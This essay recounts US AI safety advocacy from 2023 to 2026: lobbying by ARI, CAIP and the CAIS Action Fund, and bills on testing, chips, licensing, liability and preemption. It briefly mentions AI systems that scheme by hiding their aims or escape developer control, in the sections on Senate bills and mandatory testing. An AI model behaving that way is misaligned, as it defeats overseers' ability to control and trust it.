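Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) advised the administration to select developers, rather than individual models, for review, because a system's abilities depend on computing power and "scaffolding" (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) as well as the model. A developer can therefore make a system more capable without training a new model.

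### Present harms alongside catastrophe

ARI's first detailed agenda for the Trump administration was much broader than the blueprint. In March 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) sent the White House 26 recommendations: nine on national security, eight on "human flourishing" and nine on economic competitiveness. They included funding for drug discovery and rare-earth substitutes, prosecution of AI scams against old people, and faster permits for data centres. One recommendation would have required leading AI companies with government contracts to show that their models had safeguards against helping people make weapons of mass destruction.

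This breadth gave ARI something to offer officials who had no interest in AI catastrophe, and let it claim support for policies that were already popular. The recommendations praised the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against publishing intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent. Trump already supported the bill and signed it two months later, so ARI can't take much of the credit.

ARI named biology and cybersecurity as the most plausible sources of catastrophe over the next four years. The introduction to its recommendations mentioned keeping powerful systems under human control, but no recommendation dealt specifically with a system that escaped that control. Green-Lowe listed CAIP's main worries as bioweapons, intelligence explosions (in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves) and gradual disempowerment. ARI's recommendations contained a good deal about bioweapons but almost nothing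 about the other two.

Green-Lowe found that many congressional staffers had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks, or had never heard the argument explained calmly. CAIP addressed this directly by speaking openly about the risks. ARI's approach left much of this unexplained, at least in this document, though it probably made the first meeting easier to get. By 2026 ARI had become more direct, and its blueprint lists misalignment and loss of control.

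The CAIS Action Fund focused more on national security. Its *Action Fund Policy Priorities* begins with American chip manufacturing and the danger of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, then covers securing chips, preventing malicious use and cooperating with other countries. The list includes whistleblower protection and "robust measures" against national security risks, but no permits or liability rules for AI developers.

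### Requests to Congress and their results

| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Put the AI Safety Institute into law | ARI, the CAIS Action Fund and CAIP | Bills cleared committees in both chambers, but neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025 |
| Increase funding for federal AI standards and testing | ARI and the Center for AI Safety; later the Action Fund | $55 million for fiscal year 2026, including $10 million for the institute's successor |
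| Support a public research computing resource | ARI | A pilot began in 2024, but that Congress passed no law to make it permanent |
| Verify the location of advanced chips | CAIS Action Fund | A bill introduced in May 2025, with a Senate companion |
| Reward and protect people who report chip smuggling | ARI | Passed the Senate unanimously; the House version cleared committee |
| Protect AI company employees who report dangers | ARI and the CAIS Action Fund | No federal law by the end of 2025 |

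The most widely supported request was for funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. NIST housed the US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models and studied how to evaluate them. In April 2024 more than 80 organisations asked Congress to grant NIST's request for $48 million for AI work. *Leading Technology Advocacy Organizations Urge Congress to Support NIST Funding Request* (2024), published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists ARI and the Center for AI Safety, rather than its Action Fund, among the groups leading the effort. CAIP, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed the appeal.

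In January 2025 ARI was still arguing for more NIST funding. Robusto (2025), in *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, called the agency "chronically underfunded" and put the requested increase at $47.7 million. Congress later provided a total of $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work, which doesn't mean it granted the full increase. The outcome was still a partial success, since lawmakers had rejected proposed cuts to the agency.

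In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Action Fund and 24 other organisations wrote to the House asking for more. None of the leading AI developers signed, though several had joined a similar request two years earlier.

The groups also wanted Congress to establish the institute in law. In October 2024 the technology trade association ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) led a letter to congressional leaders from more than 60 organisations. The signatories included CAIP, the Action Fund, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. ARI called the measure the "single most important AI policy" lawmakers could pass before the end of the year. Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* explained that the matter was urgent because an administrative decision had created the institute, so another could change its work or abolish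 it. Congress passed neither bill, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its mission.

The research computing resource, NAIRR, would give academics access to computers they could not otherwise afford. CAIP also supported it, partly because independent researchers could use it to evaluate AI models. ARI promoted a letter supporting NAIRR from a group of start-up founders, which MacKenzie described as a new coalition in *AI Innovators Alliance Calls on Trump to Support AISI, NIST*. The letter's more than 20 signers included someone from Gastfriend's former company, DynamiCare Health. The letter showed that some small companies wanted the programme, but it was weak evidence of independent demand.

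On chip exports, both groups were willing to oppose companies they had worked with on NIST. ARI predicted that Big Tech would "whine and moan" about new export limits. In its March 2025 recommendations, it asked the Trump administration to keep and strengthen the Biden-era diffusion rule, which controlled how many advanced chips each country could buy. The Commerce Department withdrew the rule two months later.

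The Action Fund concentrated on the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill that FDD Action (2026) describes as requiring chip makers to use technical measures against smuggling. Three of the six statements that the Action Fund lists from March 2025 to March 2026 concern this bill. The group argued in *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* that the Chinese military buys and uses American chips. Its endorsement cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024.

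A chip's location can be checked by timing its reply to a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a signal takes 10 milliseconds to reach the chip and back, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund said that location checks needed no "kill switches, backdoors, or hardware changes". But its list of priorities also supports hardware that makes a chip unusable in an unauthorised country, which is in effect a kill switch. Chip makers could reasonably suspect that the milder bill was a first step towards such hardware.

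ARI's whistleblower request was broader than the smuggling bill. ARI wanted to protect employees who reported dangerous activity at AI companies even when the activity was not clearly illegal, and it suggested the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's confidential reporting system as a model. The bill that passed the Senate offers rewards and protection against retaliation to people who report export violations, according to Rocco in *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. It would not cover an engineer who reported safety concerns about her company's new model.

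### California's SB 1047

The Action Fund took a bolder position in California than in Washington. It co-sponsored SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's AI safety bill, with Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that proposes a bill or works closely with its author to pass it.

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent these models from causing or enabling "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Before training, they would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure they could shut the model down. The state's attorney general could have sued violators. Wiener removed a proposed new state agency from the bill in August 2024, and the legislature passed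 the bill at the end of that month.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. CAIP's thresholds had the same weakness. Newsom's argument would have justified a better definition of the covered models, but a broader law would also have burdened far more companies. Green-Lowe attributed the veto to political pressure from California's members of Congress, including eight Democrats who had publicly urged Newsom to veto the bill.

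Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener. It required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but did not impose SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. In its 2026 blueprint, ARI called such state laws necessary first steps, but warned that they do not ensure the published frameworks are adequate.

### The campaign against federal preemption

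In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban would have covered rules on deepfakes and discrimination as well as catastrophic risk, so opposing it suited ARI's broad programme. In early June more than 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states sent Congress a letter against the ban, StateScoop reported. ARI counted 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent among the signers.

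*Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, an online account of the letter, credits ARI, Encode, Common Sense, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition with organising it. ARI joined the other organisers in a separate appeal to the Senate, from Common Sense Media and many other organisations, that stressed the protection of children. ARI says it also publicised Republican state lawmakers' objections and helped to gather more than 25,000 voter petitions.

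On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. It is impossible to say how much ARI contributed to such a lopsided vote. Matsui (2025), a letter against a later preemption proposal, also mentions 40 state attorneys general among the ban's opponents. But the campaign shows what ARI's approach could gain, since few of these allies would have joined a campaign about human extinction, and their victory also protected state laws on frontier AI.

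ARI kept working with state legislators when proposals to preempt state AI laws returned. In one letter that ARI publicised, 51 legislators told the White House that state AI laws were consistent with conservative principles. In June 2026, ARI helped organise a letter from 203 legislators in 42 states opposing a three-year preemption clause in a draft federal bill, according to Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026).

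In September 2026 ARI announced a state policy branch. Its new staff would look for promising bills in all 50 states and offer lawmakers expertise on frontier AI and on threats to workers and families. Carson said in Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* that the states could no longer be a "secondary front", because industry was already investing heavily there.

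### Modest bills or mandatory rules

Supporters of modest bills could argue that these were more likely to pass and would build the agencies that a stricter law would need. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists "building regulatory muscle" among its ten principles. Green-Lowe did not reject such bills. CAIP endorsed about a dozen of them, and in November 2024 it organised a letter from twelve groups supporting them, according to Center for AI Policy's *Coalition Urges Congress to Pass Responsible AI Legislation Before Year End* (2024).

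But he did not want to make them CAIP's priority. They already had broad support, and he expected Congress to pass them as soon as it turned seriously to AI. ARI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, focused on these subjects and were better placed to advance them. Above all, companies could ignore NIST's voluntary standards. The export rules were binding, but Green-Lowe pointed out that they did not restrict what American AI developers could build.

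He was too optimistic about bills passing. The bills to authorise the AI Safety Institute failed even though they had sponsors from both parties and the support of most large AI companies. Their failure is also a problem for ARI's side of the argument, since asking for less did not secure a law. The groups had more success with the annual spending bills, which Congress has to pass in some form, and with stopping the preemption clause.

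The agency argument has held up better. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for national security risks. Green-Lowe objects that participation is voluntary, but the work gives federal staff practice in testing frontier models, and CAIP's own bill would also have needed staff who could do this.

His point that other groups already covered the modest bills was a good reason for CAIP to specialise, as long as donors paid for both kinds of work. By August 2026 ARI had accepted much of his case for compulsion. In its blueprint, ARI criticises self-regulation because developers can "revise their own safety commitments at will". Rocco's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance* quotes Carson comparing AI companies to carmakers, banks and drug companies, which all have to follow federal rules. The plan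 would rely on CAISI for technical analysis. CAISI had $10 million for 2026, a tenth of the annual training spending at which ARI's rules would apply to a company.

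## How the groups lobbied Congress

A group first had to reach the aides who advise members of Congress on technology, whether it wanted a licensing law or a bigger budget for NIST. Those aides usually cover several other subjects too, and many people want their time. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, told ABC News in 2024 that competing with industry's lobbyists was like trying to explain something to someone next to the stage at a heavy metal concert.

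CAIP's lobbying is the best documented because Green-Lowe described it at length in his May 2025 appeal for donations. He was trying to convince donors that the work had gone well, and most of the figures are CAIP's own.

### Getting to know the staff

CAIP lobbied mainly through half-hour in-person meetings. Green-Lowe wrote that his team met with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. The lobbyists explained the risks, told aides who else was working on them, and offered to introduce technical experts, sympathetic companies and worried constituents.

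The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) organised panels on subjects congressional aides already followed, to meet those who had never heard of it. It held briefings on Capitol Hill about AI and education in September 2024, AI and the future of music that November, and AI and cybersecurity in March 2025. An aide who handled copyright, for example, could attend the music panel for work and meet someone from CAIP. Catastrophe was not always the main topic, but Green-Lowe thought that a close look at almost any use of AI would bring up some of its more threatening risks. CAIP also hosted happy hours where aides could mix with AI researchers.

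Green-Lowe believed that op-eds and research papers changed some minds directly, but he valued them more because an aide who had seen CAIP in the news was more likely to accept a meeting and to arrive with an open mind.

ARI and the CAIS Action Fund probably needed happy hours less, because both employed former Capitol Hill chiefs of staff. Much of what is publicly known about the Action Fund's lobbying consists of endorsements and joint letters.

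### "What does group X think about your policy?"

Green-Lowe said that one of the questions aides asked most often was who would fight for or against a bill. Most offices want to support a bill only if it has a good chance of passing, which depends partly on the answer. Aides also asked which part of the public CAIP represented. This was awkward for a group that had begun with four volunteers and a few donors and still called itself a "nonpartisan research organization" in press releases. CAIP had tried to manage without staff to work on these questions, and Green-Lowe admitted that it had lost credibility as a result.

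The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) talked to other interest groups, including technology companies, open-source developers, academics, AI ethics advocates and the Recording Industry Association of America. CAIP and these groups sometimes signed each other's letters or spoke at each other's events. When they disagreed, CAIP could give an aide an accurate account of the groups' objections, and occasionally it could change a proposal to meet an objection without weakening the proposal.

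CAIP also recruited students, bringing teams from 14 universities to the Rayburn House Office Building in February 2025 to show congressional staff interactive demonstrations of AI risks. The center's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* describes the teams as "leading AI research groups", while Green-Lowe called them university AI safety teams and counted the day as CAIP's first in-person grassroots event. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, toured the exhibits for half an hour.

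The network later grew to 25 colleges. Green-Lowe thought that a single student group could seem naive, but that 20 of them together could plausibly claim to speak for "America's future". Students who join an AI safety club don't represent young Americans as a whole, but they are constituents, and a member of Congress has more reason to listen to a student from the district than to a lobbyist. CAIP was also trying to recruit volunteers through the national associations of teachers, social workers, psychologists and firefighters. It hoped to bring hundreds of people to Washington in the autumn of 2025, but it ran short of money that May.

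ARI dealt with the same problem by organising people who already had standing with Congress. It helped arrange letters signed by Republican and Democratic state legislators, from which a cautious congressional office could learn more about the politics of an issue than from a student exhibition.

### CAIP's endorsements of candidates

As a 501(c)(4), the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) could also take part in elections. In late August 2024, it checked whether candidates for president, vice president and some of the most closely watched Senate seats mentioned AI on their campaign websites. In its *Campaign AI Scorecard*, CAIP gave a red light to those who did not and urged voters to call or email them.

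CAIP then sent a questionnaire on AI safety to candidates in notable races. On 30 October, it announced its endorsement of two who took part: Tom Kean Jr., a Republican congressman from New Jersey, and Caroline Gleich, a Democrat running for the Senate in Utah (Center for AI Policy, 2024). Kean won and Gleich lost, but the endorsements could hardly have affected either race because they came only six days before the election.

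Kean later wrote to the heads of AI companies to ask how they were keeping their voluntary security commitments. Green-Lowe noted that the letter echoed some of the language in CAIP's questionnaire. CAIP may have had some influence on the letter, though Kean was already interested in AI. He had sponsored a bill on teaching AI in schools, which a House committee approved seven weeks before CAIP endorsed him.

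### What 406 meetings amount to

By May 2025, CAIP had counted 406 congressional meetings, 20 events and 46 appearances in mainstream media. It had also published 122 blog posts, 70 weekly newsletters, 16 podcast episodes and 14 research papers, and submitted 13 administrative filings, such as comments to federal agencies.

CAIP had existed for about 23 months, so it averaged nearly 18 meetings a month. If every meeting lasted half an hour, it would have spent 203 hours with congressional offices. Green-Lowe said that CAIP had two lobbyists for all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. He was registered as a lobbyist himself, but also had to run the organisation.

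That was not enough to cover Congress, since CAIP would have missed 129 of the 535 members' offices even if it had never visited the same one twice. At its average rate, and assuming one aide per meeting, CAIP could have met quarterly with about 53 aides. The rate was presumably higher once CAIP had its full staff, but even doubling it would have raised that number only to about 106. Green-Lowe's claim to have met quarterly with "most" of those responsible for AI policy is therefore believable only if he meant the offices and committees that led on the subject. Concentrating on those would have been sensible, since a few committees decide whether an AI bill advances.

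Even if CAIP's figures are accurate, they don't prove that it had influence, because offices often find it easier to humour an advocacy group with a meeting than to offend it by refusing, as Green-Lowe acknowledged. He replied that CAIP had got well past this stage, and that it routinely met repeatedly with legislative directors and committee lawyers, who also contacted it for advice. If that is right, the requests for advice are much better evidence of influence than the total number of meetings, because a busy committee lawyer has no need to ask an unwelcome group for its opinion. But Green-Lowe did not say how many requests there were, and his readers had no way to check his account.

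He credited CAIP with shifting media coverage of AI safety from suspicion of its funders to "earnest support", partly by building relationships with journalists. This is harder to accept, because CAIP averaged two media appearances a month and many other organisations were talking to the same reporters.

Green-Lowe wanted the meetings to make aides familiar with CAIP's proposals, so that they would turn to the group after a disaster or a near miss. CAIP did not expect Congress to pass its model bill in any particular year. Green-Lowe cited the PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, as laws that had been politically implausible until a crisis. He thought the AI safety movement had wasted a similar chance in spring 2023 because it had neither a concrete policy to offer nor a network of advocates to promote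 one.

On this view, the lack of a law by 2025 is weak evidence of whether CAIP was succeeding, but hardly anything else could have settled the question by then either. CAIP could also lose the relationships it had built, because congressional aides change jobs often and lobbyists who leave take their personal relationships with them.

### Changing the text of bills

Lobbyists can often achieve more by editing someone else's bill than by finding a sponsor for their own. According to Green-Lowe, three congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to legislation they were proposing. He said the edits would do things such as give a safety office more power, keep safety officials financially independent, and assign new powers to an office that could use them well. These changes closely resemble parts of CAIP's 2024 draft bill, which barred senior regulators from owning AI stocks. So writing a complete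 bill may have been useful even though no office adopted all of it, because CAIP had wording ready when an aide asked for suggestions.

Green-Lowe would not identify the offices, because that would have seriously breached Washington's norms. He said only that all three belonged to fairly senior members with significant influence over AI policy. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the drafts before and after CAIP's edits, or judge whether the staff would have made the same changes anyway. CAIP's disclosure reports are little help. Legis1 found only one that named a specific bill, the AI Labeling Act of 2023, although filers are supposed to give bill numbers. Some of the omissions might be because drafts have no number until they are introduced.

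None of the bills CAIP edited passed. Green-Lowe blamed the 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025 and passed unusually few laws. That is a fair defence of CAIP's editing, but CAIP only got its wording accepted into bills and did not change the law.

Congress has to pass some version of the defence and spending bills nearly every year, and a short AI provision can become law as part of a defence bill without needing its own vote. Green-Lowe wrote that several offices had invited CAIP to propose AI safety measures for the fiscal year 2026 bills. CAIP submitted 15 proposals and was still pressing the offices to include them when its money began to run out. These invitations are a sign of access, but offices collect many more proposals than they can get into a bill.

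### Endorsing other people's bills

Endorsing a bill publicly takes much less work than rewriting it. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their official press releases. The day after Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced a bill on AI and weapons of mass destruction in December 2024, CAIP called it "groundbreaking" in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024). Five months later, Green-Lowe told potential donors that the bill was narrow and did nothing about misaligned AI. The two judgements are consistent, but their difference in tone illustrates that advocates write endorsements partly to please sponsors.

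ARI promoted bills in batches. After the 2024 election, MacKenzie's *The Lame Duck Dozen* listed 12 that ARI wanted Congress to pass before the end of the year. Each had cleared a committee, had cosponsors from both parties and would cost less than $50 million, so an office could support any of them at little political risk. ARI's Douglass Calidas said they "should be layups", meaning easy to pass. The list included bills on deepfakes and energy permits, but also three that CAIP had publicly welcomed in September. Green-Lowe used one of those three as his main example of a bill that other advocates had neglected.

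### The DNA screening bill

Some companies make DNA to order and mail it to laboratories. Screening means checking whether the requested sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Green-Lowe feared that terrorists could soon use AI to design a biological weapon and then have the material sent to a throwaway address. He called the Nucleic Acid Screening Act probably the second most important bill on AI and biological risk introduced in 2024. He wrote that CAIP was "literally the only organization listed as an endorser" of the bill, which he found "pretty insane".

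Yadira Caraveo, a Colorado Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Republican, both doctors, sponsored the *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2024), H.R. 9194. It would have required NIST to research better screening methods and to bring companies, universities, nonprofits and customers together to agree on best practices, but it would not have required anyone to screen. Green-Lowe put the funding at $5 million, but the bill authorised that sum for each of five years, or $25 million in all. The money would have come out of funds already authorised for NIST's laboratories, and Congress would still have had to provide it in spending bills.

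The House Science Committee did publish lists of endorsers. Its page for *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), which it approved the same day, names 11, including CAIP, ARI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), a think tank, announced that it had endorsed three of the bills approved that day, but not H.R. 9194. This fits Green-Lowe's account that other groups had overlooked the DNA bill, but he is the only source for the claim that CAIP was its only listed endorser. ARI's list shows that CAIP was not the bill's only advocate by the end of 2024, even if ARI never formally endorsed it.

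Green-Lowe argued that Congress takes a lack of endorsements as a sign that experts do not consider a risk important. That may be true in general, but a lack of endorsements did not stop the DNA bill, H.R. 9194, in committee. The senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said that members had already worked out a bipartisan consensus on all nine bills under consideration, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2024), *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. The committee approved them all by voice vote, including the DNA bill and the one with 11 endorsers. Neither of those two became law. H.R. 9194 died on 3 January 2025, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*.

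CAIP also used its endorsement to argue for stronger measures, while the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, supported the same bills for nearly the opposite reason. Lucas praised the nine bills for advancing AI "without burdensome or unnecessary regulations", according to the House Science Committee's *Science Committee Passes Nine Bills to Support the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*. In *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee* (2024), published the same day, the Center for AI Policy hoped that pressure from federal grantmakers would lead most laboratories to follow the voluntary DNA standards. It also said that better safety benchmarks, which H.R. 9497 was meant to produce, would remove a common objection to mandatory audits.

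ARI kept working on DNA screening after CAIP ran short of money. In July 2025, *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (Weathers, 2025) advised the White House science office on how to carry out an executive order on biological research. It called Trump's order "bold" and said it "puts America First", language chosen for its White House readers. ARI later endorsed a bill by Senator Tom Cotton and Calidas's former employer, Senator Amy Klobuchar, that would make screening compulsory (Rocco, *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*).

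The voluntary bill returned in April 2025 as H.R. 3029, and the House passed it in July 2026. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation* stressed that the bill would improve biosecurity "without new federal mandates". The Senate then referred the bill to its Commerce Committee.

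## What Congress did with licensing and liability

By early December 2026, Congress had not required a licence for any frontier AI system or made developers liable for catastrophes, although members of both parties had been proposing versions of both ideas since 2023. The proposals became more cautious in 2024 and went in opposite directions in 2025. In the summer of 2026, two House members introduced a bill with several features of CAIP's last draft, but not its permit or liability rules.

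### The Hawley-Blumenthal framework

Senator Blumenthal chaired the Judiciary subcommittee where Sam Altman endorsed licensing in May 2023, and Senator Hawley was its senior Republican. On 8 September they published a one-page outline called the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. It proposed an independent oversight body that would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test its models before release and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules.

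The framework also proposed that the new body could take action against companies, and that people could sue them, when their systems invaded privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harm that courts recognise. This right to sue was much broader than the one in CAIP's 2025 draft, which required at least $1 billion in damage. The senators also wanted to make clear that Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, did not protect AI companies.

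Only the Section 230 proposal already existed as a bill. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced it in June, and in December Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported the licensing proposal at a hearing four days after the framework appeared. But in May 2025 Green-Lowe was still complaining that the senators had never turned their framework into a bill.

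### The Senate's forums and roadmap

Majority Leader Schumer and Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023. More than 150 people took part. At the first, Schumer asked the attendees, who included Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and he said that everyone raised a hand. A later forum covered privacy and liability, and another covered long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios".

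The four senators' roadmap, published in May 2024, did not propose licensing. It encouraged committees to consider whether the law needed new or clearer standards for holding developers, businesses and users accountable for harm. It also suggested working out when the government should require a model to be evaluated before release. The roadmap was much more specific about funding, calling for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and development. The earlier show of hands for "a role" had not committed anyone to specific regulations, and the roadmap left that choice to the committees.

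### From a licence to a veto

In April 2024 four other senators, Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King, sent the senators behind the roadmap a more specific framework for dealing with extreme risks. It covered only models that could help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. Developers would need a licence before deployment, and the licence would determine how widely they could share a model. A low-risk model might qualify for open release, while a riskier one might be available only to vetted customers. The framework listed several possible regulators, including the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency.

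They introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* with Democrat Maggie Hassan on 19 December. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, under an official with national security experience. A developer would have had to follow the office's testing standards, protect its model weights, run tests the office designed and submit the results before deploying a model. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if they were general-purpose or designed for one of the dangerous fields.

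The bill no longer mentioned a licence. After receiving a developer's notice, the office could review the model and had 90 days to finish. It could prohibit deployment if the developer had not done enough to reduce the risks. Under the April framework, a developer that heard nothing from the regulator could not release its model, but under the bill it apparently could. The bill did not expressly require a developer to wait for the review to finish, although it let the Commerce Secretary set timelines by regulation.

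Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years, and companies that broke other rules could have been fined up to $1 million a day. A developer that was refused could have asked for a second review or appealed to the Secretary. Releasing a model's weights counted as deployment, so the office could have stopped an open-weight release.

The bill also covered hardware. Chip sellers and cloud companies would have had to check the identity of foreign customers. Owners of data centres able to perform 10^20 operations a second would have had to report where the centres were. At that speed, a data centre would reach the bill's training threshold in about 12 days. Real training runs use only part of a centre's theoretical capacity, so at 40 per cent it would take about a month.

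The office would have compared what a person could do with each model to what they could do without it. If a student could already find a toxin recipe in a library, a chatbot that repeated it would add little risk. The bill barred the office from requiring tests for any risk outside chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. A model that showed signs of escaping its developer's control could therefore have passed every required test, as long as it didn't help with weapons or hacking. The bill also did not change liability.

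CAIP applauded the bill, but it had little chance of passing because that Congress ended 15 days later and Romney was retiring. It died in the Senate Commerce Committee.

Two days before the bill was introduced, a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats published a report on AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in artificial intelligence, chaired the task force, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, co-chaired it. The report made more than 80 recommendations but did not propose a licensing agency. The task force preferred that existing regulators handle AI in their own industries and that Congress legislate step by step. It found little evidence that the government should restrict open models.

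### Ted Lieu asks for a specific harm

Lieu had been one of the first members of Congress to express alarm about AI. He has a computer science degree, and in January 2023 he published an essay about AI in the *New York Times* with "freaks me out" in the headline. He wanted an expert commission to work out the details of regulation, followed by a dedicated agency to carry it out. That May he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Later, though, he wanted people calling for regulation to name the specific harm they were trying to prevent.

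That is a reasonable question for a legislator, since it is hard to write a rule against a danger nobody can describe. It is much easier to answer for some harms than others. A victim of a fake sexual image can show Congress the image, while an advocate worried about losing control of AI had mostly forecasts and laboratory experiments in 2024. The Romney group partly answered the objection by limiting its bill to a few types of weapons.

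Congress's record on deepfakes suggests that Lieu's question was common. In 2025, Congress passed a law against publishing intimate images without consent. On 13 January 2026, the Senate passed a bill to let victims sue the people who make or distribute sexual deepfakes, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). So senators were willing to create liability for harm from AI when they could identify the victim and the person responsible. However, that bill targets people who misuse AI, who have far fewer lobbyists than AI developers do.

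In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring reported that Lieu planned to push for a more drastic measure, an AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the technical means to shut down their systems, and would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. CAIP's founders had asked for a "stop button" in 2023.

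### A liability shield and a federal testing programme

The first important liability bill of 2025, the RISE Act, would have protected developers. Senator Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced it in June. It applied to AI that professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers used when serving clients. A developer would be immune from civil lawsuits over the AI's errors if it published a description of the model and its design specifications and gave professionals clear documentation of the model's limits. The developer could lose this immunity if it failed to update the documents within 30 days of discovering an important new type of failure. The immunity did not cover fraud, recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

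Under Lummis's RISE Act, a patient whose tumour was missed by a diagnostic program could still sue the doctor for relying on it carelessly, but not a developer that had met the bill's conditions. Lummis offered developers protection in exchange for transparency, while CAIP wanted them to share responsibility with the firms and people who used their models. The bill would not have protected developers in most of the disasters CAIP worried about, because it covered only professionals using AI to serve clients, not terrorists or runaway agents.

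Hawley and Blumenthal finally produced a bill on frontier AI in late September 2025, four months after Green-Lowe's complaint. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. They could not deploy a system without complying, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

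The programme would test for loss of control and "scheming" (a system hiding its real aims), which the Romney bill had kept out of mandatory testing. Developers would have to cooperate, but they would not have to pass the tests. The bill left the design of a permanent system to a plan that the Energy Secretary would send to Congress within about a year. That plan would have to include options for dealing with superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. The senators had thus replaced the licence they proposed in 2023 with compulsory testing and a plan for further measures.

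They also separated testing from liability. At about the same time, Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products. Individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. attorney general could sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings. Neither bill had become law by December 2026.

### The Great American AI Act

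For most of the next year, the White House wanted a federal AI law mainly to override state laws. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and a March 2026 legislative framework that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard".

Republicans did not always agree with the White House. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, proposed a bill that required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House told the state's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, which had cleared a state House committee without dissent, died in the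 state Senate.

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. According to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, a "remarkable shift" in Washington began with this announcement, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. At the start of June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. It made participation in its reviews voluntary (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026), but told government agencies to strengthen their own cyber defences. In the same week, OpenAI published a proposal for a federal framework and Altman met congressional leaders, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

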